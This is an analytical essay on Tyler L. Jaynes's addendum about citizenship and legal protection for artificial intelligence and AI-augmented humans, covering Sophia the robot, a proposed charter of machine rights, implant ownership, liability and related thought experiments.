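# Tyler L. Jaynes's Addendum on Citizenship for Artificial Intelligence

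## The 2020 essay and what the addendum corrects

*Citizenship as the exception to the rule* (2020), by Tyler L. Jaynes, is an article in the journal AI and Society on the legal status of artificial intelligence. It is an addendum to Jaynes's earlier essay, *Legal personhood for artificial intelligence* (2019), which contains a draft charter of rights for machines that hold citizenship. In the addendum, Jaynes corrects the essay's terms and adds an argument that AI built into human bodies might gain legal protection without any change in the law, or that the people who have it might lose theirs.

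Jaynes earned a philosophy degree at Utah Valley University in 2018 and was a graduate student in bioethics at Albany Medical College, in New York State, when the addendum appeared. Jaynes's curriculum vitae also lists unpaid posts at the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. One was as secretary of a group drafting recommendations on how organisations should govern AI.

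A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. The status has never depended on having a single mind or body. Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, traces its use for groups to medieval church lawyers, who began to treat a monastery or a diocese as legally separate from the people who ran it. Commercial lawyers later used the same idea to shield investors from a company's bankruptcy. Citizenship is the narrower status of legal membership in a state, with the rights and duties that come with it. A foreign tourist is a legal person in the country visited but not a citizen of it. Personhood ordinarily comes before citizenship, but Jaynes started from a case in which a state seemed to have granted citizenship without first granting personhood.

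### A robot citizen

In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at the Future Investment Initiative, a business conference in Riyadh, that it had granted citizenship to a humanoid robot named Sophia. Jaynes cites a DW news report, *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017), for the event. According to that report, the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics built Sophia, whose face can mimic 62 human expressions. Korosec reported that week in *Saudi Arabia’s Newest Citizen Is a Robot* (2017) that the grant was the first by any country.

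Two weeks later, Katznelson (2017) wrote in *AI Citizen Sophia and Legal Status* that Saudi Arabia had "ostensibly" granted the citizenship, and that the lack of published details had led people to suspect a publicity stunt. Saud Qahtani, an adviser to the Royal Court, gave this suspicion some support by describing the nationality and passport as a symbolic gesture to present Neom, a planned $500 billion city, as WEE Portal reported. The following year, it was still unclear whether Sophia had received the rights that normally come with citizenship, according to Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* (2018).

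None of this proves that the grant was void. Pagallo (2018) points out in *Vital, Sophia, and Co* that states have always had wide discretion over whom or what they recognise as a legal person, and that some of their decisions have been bizarre. A status granted for promotional reasons can still be valid. But apart from the passport, these accounts mention nothing that citizenship newly allowed Sophia to do. Jaynes conceded in the essay that such citizenship offers few useful protections, "if any are granted at all", and adds in the addendum that Saudi Arabia has still not explained what rights Sophia holds. Sophia matters to Jaynes as a precedent, but the precedent is weak because its legal content is uncertain.

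### The argument of the essay

In the 2020 essay, Jaynes assumes that states around the world will grant citizenship to artificial entities such as Sophia, an assumption given in the abstract. Jaynes then asks what rights a machine citizen would need, without trying to prove that machines should become citizens.

The central term is non-biological intelligence (NBI), which in the essay means all computer-based intelligence and any intelligence from beyond Earth. A footnote extends the term to humans with bionically enhanced bodies, on the ground that their intelligence would not occur naturally on this planet. An NBI's body might be a robot, a single computer or the whole Internet.

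Jaynes rejects some legal scholars' proposal to make consciousness the test for personhood. Jaynes argues that conscious experience differs between individuals and that humans have little idea how even other animals perceive the world. A fixed definition of consciousness for machines is therefore unattainable in practice, and it would be a "capricious standard" for deciding who counts as a moral actor or a legal person. Jaynes also criticizes the Turing Test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a human's. Examiners know in advance that one participant is a machine, so they look for slips, but people can fumble questions about emotion too. Jaynes thinks that if anything could settle the matter, it would be long contact with many people, for instance by having the machine lecture to students or serve in a shop.

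In place of consciousness Jaynes turns to Christopher Stone, who argued in a 1972 law article, *Should Trees Have Standing?*, that natural objects could have legal rights. Jaynes takes four criteria from Stone for a holder of legal rights:

1. Some public body with authority must be prepared to review actions that appear to infringe the right.
2. The entity must be able to start legal action at its own behest.
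3. In deciding whether to grant relief, the court must take injury to that entity into account.
4. The relief must benefit the entity itself.

Jaynes holds that an advanced machine with citizenship could argue in court for a right it had lost. Judges might be slow to see how anyone could harm a machine, but Jaynes suggests that comparing it to a child born into plantation slavery could help them see this sooner. On Jaynes's account, the machine's ability to recognise damage to itself would be enough for legal relief to benefit it.

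All four criteria depend on what courts and public bodies do, a difficulty Jaynes does not address. A river can meet them in a country whose courts hear cases on its behalf, and enslaved people failed them wherever courts refused to hear their claims. A machine would likewise meet them once the law already treated it as a holder of rights, and Jaynes assumes something close to that by starting from citizenship. So the criteria cannot show that a machine ought to have rights. They are better at showing what a grant of citizenship must include to be more than ceremonial. On the published accounts, Sophia's would fall short, since nobody reported that a Saudi court would hear a claim brought for the robot.

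Jaynes also gives a more practical reason in the essay for granting machines legal standing. A system that writes its own code may follow instructions that its programmer never gave and cannot trace. If it causes harm, the programmer's intent no longer explains what happened. Jaynes objects that if courts simply made the owner pay, nobody would examine whether the machine had acted on its own, and the owner might face criminal charges for conduct they never intended. Jaynes therefore argues that systems should receive protection once they can develop code beyond what their human author meant them to do. Protection should also extend to people who use bionics to make up for a defect or an injury, because the law might come to doubt their "complete humanness".

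Jaynes offers eight rights as an example of such protection. Each begins with the words "All non-biological intelligences, whether developed by human hands or not". In summary, an NBI has the right to:

1. express itself, with its observations and opinions counting as its own whether or not it is conscious of the fact;
2. life, liberty and security of the person;
3. own the components it needs, and other non-biological components that it buys, receives as gifts or assembles itself;
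4. recognition as a person before the law, including an attorney, protection from testifying against itself and indictment before a grand jury;
5. equality before the law and protection from discrimination;
6. seek freedom from servitude, a right that covers the parts it needs in order to function as an intelligent entity, whatever patents humans hold on them, but not cosmetic extras;
7. seek representation in court, either by a human or by another expert system that the law accepts in that role;
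8. protection from arbitrary lawsuits, meaning suits that turn on something it cannot competently understand, such as human emotion.

Jaynes derives most of the list from its first item. A being with the right to express itself must be able to use that right to defend its life and property, and a being with those rights must count as a person before the law. These steps follow less strictly than Jaynes suggests. Companies own property and sue without any right to life, so legal systems already grant the rights of persons separately. A legislature could accept the third right for machines and refuse the second without contradicting itself.

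Some of the most concrete passages concern how a machine's life would differ from a human's. Cutting the power would not be murder, because the machine's personality resumes when the power returns, but altering the code that holds its sense of self might be. Jaynes also raises a problem with imprisonment that he does not solve. A court could lock up one copy of a convicted machine while a backup ran elsewhere. Punishing the backup without trial would violate the presumption of innocence, and a new trial might lack usable evidence.

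The rest of the essay deals with the companies that would have to pay for this. If a machine may not be a slave, its developer could recover the investment only by employing it. Jaynes estimates that a machine on a graduate's average wage would earn about $2.1 million over thirty years of forty-hour weeks. He compares the arrangement to that of immigrants who once worked off the cost of their passage to America, although the machine, unlike the immigrants, would not have chosen to enter it.

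### What changed in the addendum

AI and Society received the essay in October 2018, put it online on 25 June 2019 and printed it in 2020, the year Jaynes cites for it. Jaynes submitted the addendum on 23 February 2020, and the journal accepted it on 28 October 2020 and printed it in 2021. The addendum is twenty pages long, compared with twelve for the essay. The journal labelled the essay "Original Article" and the addendum "Open Forum". Jaynes evidently kept revising the addendum after submitting it, since it refers to the aftermath of George Floyd's death in May 2020.

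Jaynes presents the addendum as an expansion of the essay and names no critic of it. Jaynes's main correction comes early, with the admission that the essay's account of NBI "muddled" how people might use the term when they mean computer intelligence. Readers could hardly tell whether a claim about NBI concerned a robot, an extraterrestrial or a person with a bionic arm.

The remedy is a table of fifteen terms. Four of the definitions come from IEEE standards and the rest are by Jaynes, who notes that many of the phrases are new to scholarship. These are the ones that matter for the argument:

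- Machine intelligence is the whole range of computer-generated intelligence. It leaves out any merger with a human that needs organic matter to work.
- A self-learning AI system is built to extend its own functions or code. Jaynes contrasts it with a dormant or static system, which stays fixed to its tasks unless an intelligent agent changes it from outside.
- NBI now means intelligence that can develop a sense of consciousness or sentience without natural biochemistry and without human biotechnological experiments.
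- A non-biological intelligence system, or NBIS, is an NBI that develops such a sense through a computerised system.
- An augmented human, in Jaynes's abbreviation TABHI, is a person whose natural intelligence computing technology extends beyond its biological norms. Drugs that sharpen the mind do not count.
- Non-biological human intelligence arises from the union of two "human" subjects inside a virtual environment. Jaynes uses it for a thought experiment about a digital child.

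The table also has gaps. It has no row for "AIS" (artificial intelligence system), which several of its definitions use, or for "CI" (computer intelligence), which Jaynes often uses. A person who copied an existing mind onto a computer would not fit any row, because the only one for digital humans covers those who began life there.

The new terms also change the meaning of older sentences. Jaynes replaces "NBI" with "[NBIS]" when quoting the essay in the addendum, including in the passage about machines that write their own code. In 2019 that passage covered any system that could do this. With the new term, it covers only systems that are also conscious or sentient, a much smaller group and perhaps an empty one.

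Jaynes also corrects a footnote in the essay about how to treat people enhanced by machines. The footnote suggested that it might be prudent to treat them as "sociopathic or emotionally depressed individuals", because their actions would be harder to predict than those of a machine alone. In the addendum, Jaynes limits the remark to enhancements of the brain's processing, so it doesn't apply to bionic limbs. Jaynes now uses "depressed" to describe a body that fails to process mood-related neurotransmitters because its neural processing has sped up, and explicitly distinguishes this from the psychiatric diagnosis. Jaynes now compares such people to a person diagnosed with Asperger's, or a "high-functioning" person on the autism spectrum, whose non-verbal communication might suffer while motivation stayed intact.

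This is milder, but it has no better support. Jaynes cites no study for the proposed effect on neurotransmitters or for the likeness to autism, and acknowledges later in the addendum that the needs of cybernetically enhanced people are unknown because there are no cases to observe. Jaynes also does not explain the word "sociopathic" or return to the claim about unpredictable behaviour, which was the essay's only reason for treating these people differently.

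### Four cases under both sets of terms

The table below shows the effect of the new vocabulary by sorting four cases under the essay's definitions and then under the addendum's. Only the placement of Sophia is Jaynes's own.

| Case | Essay | Addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | NBI, and the baseline for judging others | Machine intelligence; an NBIS only if conscious or sentient |
| Smartphone user | Ordinary human being | Arguably an augmented human |
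| Wearer of a self-learning neural implant | Possibly an NBI | Augmented human, outside NBI |
| Human mind born inside a computer | NBI, because computer-based | Non-biological human intelligence, outside NBI |

The 2020 essay grouped the implant wearer and the digital mind with search engines and hypothetical aliens, while the addendum's table gives each of the two its own category. But the implant wearer might also count as a cybernetic organism, which Jaynes defines as a merger of human and machine intelligence that nobody can truly classify as either computer-based or organic. Jaynes does not say at what point an augmented human becomes one.

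The addendum seems to change the status of smartphone users. In the essay, Jaynes denied the eight rights to the phone and left its owner's status unchanged. The addendum defines an unaugmented human as someone who does not rely on computing to gain or keep knowledge. Relying on books is allowed, but a person who depends on a phone for directions and facts would seem to count as augmented, and Jaynes writes that humans across the world already are. However, Jaynes also introduces augmentation as building devices into the human form, which excludes a phone carried in a pocket. On the broad reading, almost every adult in a rich country is an augmented human, so the category no longer distinguishes the people whose legal status worries Jaynes.

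Sophia's case is more damaging because an NBIS must develop a sense of consciousness or sentience, and Jaynes offers no evidence that Sophia has. Jaynes even grants in the addendum that the limits of the robot's "knowledge" and "will" are open to argument, yet its first paragraph refers to "NBIS citizens like Sophia the Robot". So either the definition or the example is wrong, and Sophia is Jaynes's only example of a machine citizen.

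The consciousness condition is also hard to reconcile with the essay, where Jaynes called consciousness a capricious standard. Jaynes never asks a court to apply the addendum's definition of an NBIS, but the term is also used outside the table, in discussing how an NBIS might gain legal protection or citizenship. Nobody could tell whether that had happened without first deciding which systems belong to the class. The essay was not wholly consistent either. After dismissing consciousness as a standard, Jaynes warned that existing law could not accommodate advanced AI once someone had determined that the AI was conscious.

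Jaynes could have made a simpler correction by attaching the charter to self-learning AI systems. The essay's threshold for protection was the ability to write code beyond the programmer's intent, and the addendum's definition of a self-learning system comes close to describing that ability. With that change, the charter would have needed no theory of consciousness, and engineers could have determined from Sophia's software whether it qualified.

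The charter's eight rights belong to "all non-biological intelligences" (NBIs), and in the essay Jaynes meant them to cover people with bionic bodies. The sixth right was to prevent anyone from forcing an enhanced person into slavery, and Jaynes wanted enhanced soldiers to be able to retire rather than serve until they died. Under the addendum's new definitions these people are no longer NBIs, but Jaynes neither redrafts the charter nor says whether it still covers them. They would keep their ordinary human rights as long as the law still regarded them as human.

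## How AI inside a human body might gain legal protection

The addendum's central argument concerns people whose bodies contain AI. Jaynes thinks that if the law keeps treating them as ordinary humans, the AI inside them might gain protection that no legislature or court meant to give it. If the law stops treating them that way, they might lose their rights and even their nationality.

### The argument in steps

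Jaynes announces the conclusion in the introduction and scatters the reasons over later pages. In order, they are roughly these:

1. Citizens may alter their own bodies. Jaynes rests this on self-identity, which leaves governments little room to dictate anyone's appearance or biological functions.
2. The citizen can claim ownership of an implanted system, and this makes it part of them in more than a physical sense.
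3. The law has no rule for when a biological human becomes a cyborg, because nobody has needed one.
4. The citizen therefore remains a full legal person, and the protection of that person reaches the AI inside without new legislation.

Jaynes asserts in the addendum that AI could gain protection or citizenship through "integration" into the human form, but never spells out the final inference from integration to legal status. Jaynes limits the argument to "politically libertarian" societies, meaning those that put individual liberty first.

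Suppose Ruth, an accountant born in Ohio, buys a brain implant that learns from her neural signals and helps her remember and calculate. Jaynes writes that people with enough money face no legal limit on how much of their bodies they can change. But Ruth can only buy what a company may lawfully sell, so the law would have to permit the device too. In *Everyday Cyborgs*, Quigley and Ayihongbe (2018) describe how British and EU rules permit such devices. The rules treat implants as products with risks and a market, and contain little about the people who will be joined to them.

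Next, the law would have to treat the implant both as Ruth's property and as part of Ruth. Jaynes conflates the two, although they usually exclude each other. Ruth owns her car, which is not part of her, but she can't mortgage a part of her body such as her hand. If the implant became part of her in the same way, it would be odd to say that anyone, including Ruth, owned it.

The penalty for damaging an artificial limb can depend on whether the law treats it as property or as part of the body. In Motherboard's *Is Harm to a Prosthetic Limb Property Damage or Personal Injury?*, the Oxford researchers Imogen Goold, Cressida Auckland and Hannah Maslen compare English sentences for the two kinds of harm. Damaging a detached prosthetic arm worth less than £5,000 might bring up to three months in custody, while injuring a biological arm could bring three years or more. The article also describes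 a quadriplegic veteran, Mr. Collins, who spent 11 months in bed waiting for a replacement after an airline damaged his powered mobility device beyond repair in 2009. The airline offered up to $1,500, the value of the device, but eventually paid $20,000 after his lawyer argued that the machine had worked as his legs and lower torso. The payment gives Jaynes some support, though Motherboard reports no ruling that the device was part of Collins's body.

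Asking wearers would not settle the matter either. Harmon, Brown and colleagues found in *Body Extension and the Law* that some of the prosthesis users they spoke to switched easily between calling their legs objects and calling them parts of themselves. The group was small, but nothing suggests a larger one would be more consistent. Lawyers and philosophers have not agreed on an answer. A University of Birmingham (2023) workshop report still lists body parts, parts of the mind, mere things and "something else entirely" as possibilities for an implanted device.

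Jaynes is more convincing in saying that the law has no test for when a human becomes a cyborg. The law does have other boundaries, and the University of Birmingham's *Introducing Everyday Cyborgs 2.0* lists several, including those between person and thing, internal and external, and biological and synthetic. Since the law has no rule by which an implant can end Ruth's humanity, she stays human by default. Her status doesn't settle the implant's, so a court can go on classifying the implant as a thing.

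### Protecting Ruth without giving the implant rights

Suppose a court accepts that the implant is part of Ruth. A hacker then wipes it, and she sues for personal injury. The court measures her loss and awards her the money. By the criteria Jaynes took from Christopher Stone, Ruth, not the implant, is the rights holder. The implant is protected as part of her body, like her kidney, and that doesn't make it a citizen. If she later replaces it with a newer model and has the old one destroyed, nobody can object on its behalf.

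Jaynes had already allowed for this objection in footnote 61 of the 2020 essay, granting that someone could call smartphones and laptops extensions of their owner, unable to hold rights independently. The devices would still have legal protection, but only through the owner's rights to expression and privacy. The same reasoning applies more strongly to an implant, which is a closer extension of its owner than a phone is. The AI gains protection against outsiders for as long as Ruth wants to keep it.

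Jaynes's best reply is that the implant, unlike a kidney, helps Ruth make decisions. Suppose that after ten years the implant and her brain have adapted to each other so closely that no engineer could say which of them produced a given decision. When Ruth signs a contract or casts a vote, the law gives effect to a choice that is partly the machine's. It cannot respect her will without also respecting the implant's contribution, though no legislature has voted for that. This would be a real change, and it could happen without anyone noticing.

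That would still not create a second rights holder. If nobody can separate Ruth's contribution from the AI's, Ruth is the only decision-maker to protect. If somebody can, footnote 61 applies again. So the argument supports the conclusion that AI could come to exercise legal powers through a citizen without having any legal status of its own, which is weaker than the addendum's talk of AI gaining citizenship.

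### The reverse route

Jaynes also has the opposite worry, that augmented people could lose legal protection. Self-learning systems already do work that once required an educated human, and Jaynes cites legal scholars who argue that software trusted with managing property could also carry out civic duties. If society refuses to accept this, Jaynes writes, it will "inevitably" stop regarding sufficiently augmented people as human. They would have a "pseudohuman" status without basic human rights, whether they were born in a country or naturalised there. Jaynes draws on the philosopher Richard Rorty here, and the essay had used the word "pseudohumans" for enemies whom people dehumanise to justify cruelty in war.

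For Ruth to end up in this position, the law would have to hold that:

1. no AI can have civic status, however capable it is;
2. an AI inside a person disqualifies that person too;
3. human rights depend on what someone's body or mind consists of, and birth to human parents is not enough;
4. citizenship ends when a citizen no longer meets this standard.

A country can refuse legal status to machines without refusing it to the people who wear them, just as a state that denies companies the vote does not take it away from their shareholders. A nonpersonhood statute that only barred courts from recognising AI as a legal person would not change the status of a wearer such as Ruth. Jaynes gives no reason why the exclusion should extend from the device to its wearer, apart from the human habit of dehumanising outsiders. In the essay, Jaynes rejected that inference outright, arguing that a bionically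 enhanced human does not stop being human because their intelligence exceeds the accepted human range.

The essay also offers a starting point for a safeguard. Jaynes compares the question of where a human self ends to organ donation, in which doctors remove no organs if there is even a slight chance that the donor is not brain dead. A court could apply the same caution to Ruth and treat her as human as long as any human sense of self might remain.

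The two routes also make opposite assumptions about whether the law distinguishes humans from cyborgs. Ruth's implant gains protection because the law does not, whereas Ruth loses her own protection because it does. Both could not happen to her at once, but the first could lead to the second. Judges might find that companies were using implants to get constitutional protection for their software, and respond by excluding people whose decisions came mostly from a machine. Jaynes does not make this connection, but it would supply a cause for the reverse route, and the addendum gives none.

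### Could an implant cost someone their citizenship?

Nationality law makes the last step of this route difficult, at least in the United States. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, everyone born or naturalised in the country and subject to its jurisdiction is a citizen. In *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), the government argued that Beys Afroyim, a naturalised American, had lost his citizenship by voting in an Israeli election. The Supreme Court ruled for Afroyim, holding that Congress cannot take away a person's citizenship unless they voluntarily give it up. Ruth does not voluntarily give up her citizenship by having surgery.

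A government might argue that Ruth was no longer one of the "persons" covered by the Fourteenth Amendment. Jaynes could point to *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens even if they were free. But the Fourteenth Amendment overturned that decision by making birth on American soil a basis for citizenship, and an implant would not change where Ruth was born.

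Jaynes mistakenly suggests that augmented people might avoid a lack of nationality if a body such as the United Nations classified them as "nationless persons". The 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national under its law, so the classification would only confirm that they lack a nationality. It can still be useful, because countries that joined the convention owe stateless people access to courts and, in many cases, identity and travel papers. The United States has not joined. A second convention, from 1961, is closer to what Jaynes wants because it forbids member states, with some exceptions, from withdrawing a person's nationality if this would leave the person stateless.

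People with implants already lose legal permissions, though on a much smaller scale. According to the University of Birmingham's *Embodiment and the Everyday Cyborg* (2021), some people with implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm, have to give up their work or their driving licences. Officials can justify such restrictions one at a time on safety grounds, without deciding that the person is not human. Restrictions like these seem a more likely future for Ruth than statelessness.

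Jaynes nevertheless wants regulators to settle who qualifies as a citizen before they encourage or deter the joining of humans and computers. The addendum puts these questions to them:

- Do bionically enhanced humans have a greater or a lesser claim to citizenship?
- Who counts as bionically enhanced?
- Should different laws apply to enhanced citizens, in order to prevent elitism or segregation?
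- Do androids have a claim to citizenship, if that means integrated systems that are more machine than human?

Under the Constitution, enhanced people who are already American citizens have the same claim to legal protection as anyone else. The claim is less settled for immigrants, since countries choose whom to admit. Jaynes's example is a scholar who qualifies for a work visa only because of an implant. The proposal for separate laws for enhanced citizens is risky because it could create the segregation that Jaynes hopes to prevent.

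### Repossession, work and voting

Jaynes's most immediate concern in the addendum is who owns an implant that someone else has paid for. He fears that a lender could repossess one as it would a car, and that removal outside a proper medical setting could kill the patient. Ordinary law already offers some defence, because an American lender may seize goods without a court order only if it does so without breaching the peace. Removing an implant from an unwilling borrower's body would plainly be a breach.

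Switching a device off remotely requires no surgery. A Scientia article on Quigley's research warns that manufacturers who "brick" consumer electronics as a penalty for unauthorised use could do devastating harm by doing the same to pacemakers or insulin pumps. Disabling Ruth's implant may be a contract dispute if the implant is a licensed product, but it looks more like an assault if the implant is part of her person.

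Jaynes also asks whether patients who test an experimental limb should keep it when the trial ends, and whether insurers or governments should pay for it. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, could not keep her experimental brain implant. It warned her of coming seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself, but its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. Surgeons removed the implant against her wishes after she had tried to buy it, MIT Technology Review reported in 2023. More than 350 other patients kept their retinal implants but lost a dependable source of repairs after Second Sight abandoned the technology, IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022.

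Neither company was a lender collecting a debt, so these cases differ from the one Jaynes imagined, but they are more damaging to the addendum's main argument. Leggett's device had become part of her in every sense she cared about, but she did not own it, and the law did not treat her attachment as a substitute for ownership. The most advanced implants are often experimental, so the AI that has most plausibly merged with a person may be the one that person is least likely to own.

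Recent neurotechnology laws mostly deal with privacy. Colorado and California extended privacy protection to data from people's nervous systems in 2024, and Montana did so in 2025. These laws would restrict what a company could do with recordings from Ruth's brain, but they would not give rights to her implant or require its maker to keep it running.

Jaynes points out that a person generally needs citizenship or some other authorisation to hold a job. If Ruth came to count as a cyborg under the law, it might be unclear whether the permission she held as a human still applied. The more immediate danger is that employers might prefer, or come to require, workers with bionic limbs. Jaynes also worries that parents might feel obliged to buy memory implants for their children, and that athletes' "smart" limbs might count as cheating.

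The worry about voting is that an implant could nudge its wearer towards the weaker candidate, even when the stronger one shares many of the wearer's values. If many implants did this, they could weaken a political system without any voter noticing. Ruth would still have one vote, but she might not be able to tell the implant's influence from her own opinion. This would differ from the advice voters have always taken, because she can argue with a friend or ignore a newspaper.

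### A prosthetic that acts first

Jaynes gives a more mechanical version of the same problem. A self-learning prosthetic uses nerve signals to predict what its wearer wants. It might start a movement before the brain's signal to cancel it arrives, and the wearer would then do something they had already decided against.

In *The legal ambiguity of advanced assistive bionic prosthetics* (2021), Jaynes imagines a criminal case. Sergeant Güntherson, a retired soldier who lost his left arm in combat, is testing a self-learning replacement that has no sense of touch. A nurse, Missus Smith, accuses him of groping her during several rehabilitation sessions, and he reacts with confusion or indignation. After a training period, the arm is supposed to work without conscious thought, so the court must decide whether he intended the movements, had an impulse he was unaware of, or had no part in them.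 Jaynes thinks the court should next examine the manufacturer, the programmer and the technicians. If none of them is at fault, it should question whether the arm's software is sentient.

The case illustrates well how hard it could be to separate a wearer's intentions from a machine's predictions. But its last step is a mistake, because failing to find a guilty human is not evidence that the arm is sentient, and Jaynes stipulates that this one has no sentience comparable to a human's. A criminal court could acquit Güntherson because the prosecution had not proved intent, without naming another culprit. Smith could still seek compensation from the manufacturer, since product liability often does not require proof of fault.

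In a second scenario from the article, an earthquake injures two workers and wrecks their AI-dependent prosthetic limbs. Jaynes notes that they might recover only the cost of repair or replacement, while a worker who lost a biological limb could also claim for emotional harm. The outcome might depend on where the limb stored what it had learned. A copy in the cloud could be loaded into a new device, but if the limb stored everything locally, that data would be lost and a new limb would have to learn the wearer's movements from scratch. This loss, which money for a new device does not cover, is a better argument for treating a prosthetic as part of the body than any in the addendum.

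In a section called "The limits of Homo sapiens", Jaynes asks whether technology counts as an extension of the individual. Jaynes proposes sorting people into categories such as biologically natural, genetically manipulated, computer-aided and cybernetically enhanced, but declines to say what protection each should have. The article is more definite about AI, proposing that a computer's "will", rather than its consciousness, should be enough for basic legal protection.

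Jaynes now says that AI-dependent limbs raise no new question about their wearers' personhood until the device's power extends to the central nervous system or the device shows a will separable from its "host". In the addendum's implant argument, AI gained protection by merging with a person, whereas here it would gain protection by becoming distinguishable from one. This change avoids the结 problem in footnote 61, but it is inconsistent with the claim that protection could arrive without a change in the law, because a court or legislature would have to adopt the test of will.

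### Extra duties for augmented people

Jaynes proposed in the addendum that augmented people should carry more responsibilities than others, partly to slow the spread of implants among the rich. The hope was that implants might then reach everyone else sooner, or at least that researchers would have time to study the effects. In *On human genome manipulation and Homo technicus*, Jaynes (2021) applies this idea to liability, proposing that the more augmented people are, the greater the penalties they should face in cases such as property damage.

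The article arranges people along a spectrum that runs towards autonomous AI. People who use ordinary technology or have had gene therapy are at the low end, followed by those with simple devices that do not learn, such as pacemakers. People with technologies that alter their intelligence rank higher, and augmenting the brain should carry the heaviest legal responsibilities. An implant's place also depends on its purpose. One that controls a neurological disorder ranks with pacemakers, but one that only improves performance does not, so Ruth, who wanted to be a better accountant, would face the stricter rules.

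Two features of this scheme are hard to reconcile with Jaynes's other claims. The addendum relied on a citizen's freedom to alter their own body, but the later article calls augmentation "a privilege, not a right". A government that can refuse people implants can prevent AI from gaining protection through them. Jaynes also suggests that tests for biological humanness may be immoral, and compares forcing people to prove that gene therapy or genetic manipulation has altered them to segregation by skin colour. Yet many implants are invisible from outside, so a court that set Ruth's liability by her degree of augmentation would first have to find out what was implanted in her head.

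## The supporting arguments from data, emotion, science fiction and hardware

Jaynes spends much of the addendum on subjects other than implants. He discusses biased data, asks whether emotion needs a body, uses Japanese animation as evidence about human behaviour and predicts faster computers. He rarely explains how these subjects relate to legal protection.

### Bias in people and in data

Jaynes writes "bias" in quotation marks when he means a person's own preferences, which he considers part of what makes people individuals, and without quotation marks when he means the limits of a dataset. He argues that calls to program bias out of software confuse the two. In his view, programmers who removed one person's preferences would only replace them with someone else's, and nobody can remove the limits of the data because every dataset leaves something out. As an example of such limits, he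 cites a study of health records from 216,221 adult patients at two American medical centres, in a country of more than 300 million people.

The study covered less than 0.1% of the population, but that alone does not make it biased. A random sample of a few thousand people can describe a country fairly well. Bias arises when the people left out differ in some relevant way from those included, as they might if neither centre treated many rural patients. Researchers can often reduce it by collecting more data or giving under-represented groups more weight. Jaynes is right that no dataset is complete, but that doesn't make efforts to correct bias pointless.

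The distinction also fails in practice. Jaynes writes that bias in a system is present only in the data left out. Suppose a company trains a hiring program on every decision its managers ever made. No data is missing, yet if the managers turned down qualified women, the program will probably learn to do the same, because the data contains their preferences. Jaynes also puts "bias" in quotation marks in the sentence about missing data, although by his own rule the quotation marks mean that the word refers to human preferences.

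Jaynes raised a related worry that has held up better. He wondered what would happen if a self-learning system built a new model from calculated data instead of observations. He thought programmers rarely, if ever, mistook machine-generated data for real data. Training on machine-generated text has since become common. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained a series of models on the output of earlier ones, the models gradually lost the rarer features of the original data.

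### The party that followed its software

To show where prediction might lead, Jaynes imagines an American party that uses a self-learning system to choose its candidate against an incumbent. The system accounts for gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries to favour one party, and recommends an independent with no strong ties to either side. The party picks the runner-up instead and loses heavily. It then uses the system's results in a contest for a lesser office and wins, so it adopts the method for major elections. Its traditional positions weaken with each contest until it has no clear position.

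Jaynes thinks that such systems could split the main American parties and perhaps even lead to a second civil war. He also doubts their reliability, because many people do not answer surveys and the electorate keeps changing. He compares their guesswork to Netflix recommending the BBC's *Sherlock* to someone who has watched the 2009 film *Sherlock Holmes*.

But in the scenario the party wins when it uses the system. The party suffers because it cares more about winning than about its programme, and a party that followed human pollsters could suffer in the same way. None of this requires the software to have rights, so the scenario supports regulating campaigns more than it supports protecting machines.

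### Liability and disclaimers

Jaynes connects data to legal status through liability. A programmer may not know that their software can produce biased results, and someone else may copy it into a self-learning system that does things its author never considered. Jaynes asks whether the author, the organisation that paid for the work or the machine should be liable. In a footnote, he draws on the philosopher David Gunkel to argue that a machine could be liable only if it had responsibilities to society, and that this would require some legal protection.

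A machine with no property could not compensate anyone, but this is a reason to give machines rights only if one already wants them to be liable. A court can make the owner or manufacturer pay, and a legislature can require them to carry insurance, without deciding the machine's status.

As a practical measure, Jaynes proposes that programmers add disclaimers to their code stating what they intend it for and what its datasets leave out. People who reuse the code would know its limits, and courts would have evidence of intent if the code caused harm. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed something similar in 2019 with "model cards", short documents that describe a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. Many developers now publish them.

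Disclaimers might not protect programmers as well as Jaynes expects. A warning that a medical program had no data on children would help show that the programmer did not intend it for them. But if the programmer then sold it to a children's hospital, the warning would be evidence that they knew of the danger. A disclaimer also describes the code as the programmer left it, so it becomes less useful once a self-learning system has rewritten that code, which is the case that worried Jaynes.

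### The child without a body

Some people argue that a being needs legal personality only if it can express emotion or feel pleasure and pain. Jaynes examines this condition with a thought experiment in which people can give up their bodies to move their minds into a computer. The first generation finds that emotions no longer feel as they did, because no signals arrive from the gut or other organs. They work out which emotion fits a situation by remembering how it felt when they had bodies.

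They then have a child inside the computer, a blank slate with none of its parents' memories. The child has no bodily feelings to remember, and its parents notice that it seems to think before responding to their emotions with one of its own. Jaynes asks whether this child is still human "to the fullest extent", and thinks the question matters for what people would expect of machine citizens.

The thought experiment partly assumes its own conclusion, because Jaynes builds a disputed theory of emotion into it. William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. If he was right, the uploaded people would lose their emotions. On other theories, a faithful copy of the brain might keep them. The evidence from patients is mixed. George Hohmann reported in 1966 that men with spinal cord injuries felt less fear and anger than before, but later studies found that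 such patients still had intense emotions. These patients also still received some signals from their bodies.

Jaynes also argues in the opposite direction, that emotion cannot be merely a biochemical response or gut feeling because the child has no biological body. This follows only if the child really has emotions, which the story leaves in doubt. Jaynes acknowledges that he is assuming the child can only work out logically what it ought to feel.

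The story is more useful as a test of consistency. Anyone who would protect the child regardless of what it felt cannot refuse to protect a machine merely because it lacks bodily emotion. They could still treat the two differently because the child has human parents, and Jaynes's own table of terms puts digital children and machines in different categories. In any case, the law does not require emotion, since it recognises companies, and people in a coma keep their rights.

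### Did fiction invent the mobile phone?

Jaynes notes that a similar situation occurs in *Sword Art Online*, a Japanese series by Reki Kawahara. He claims that such stories influence which technologies people build. He also claims that writers base their imagined societies on real ones, so their characters' behaviour can serve as "simulated reactions" to technologies that do not exist yet.

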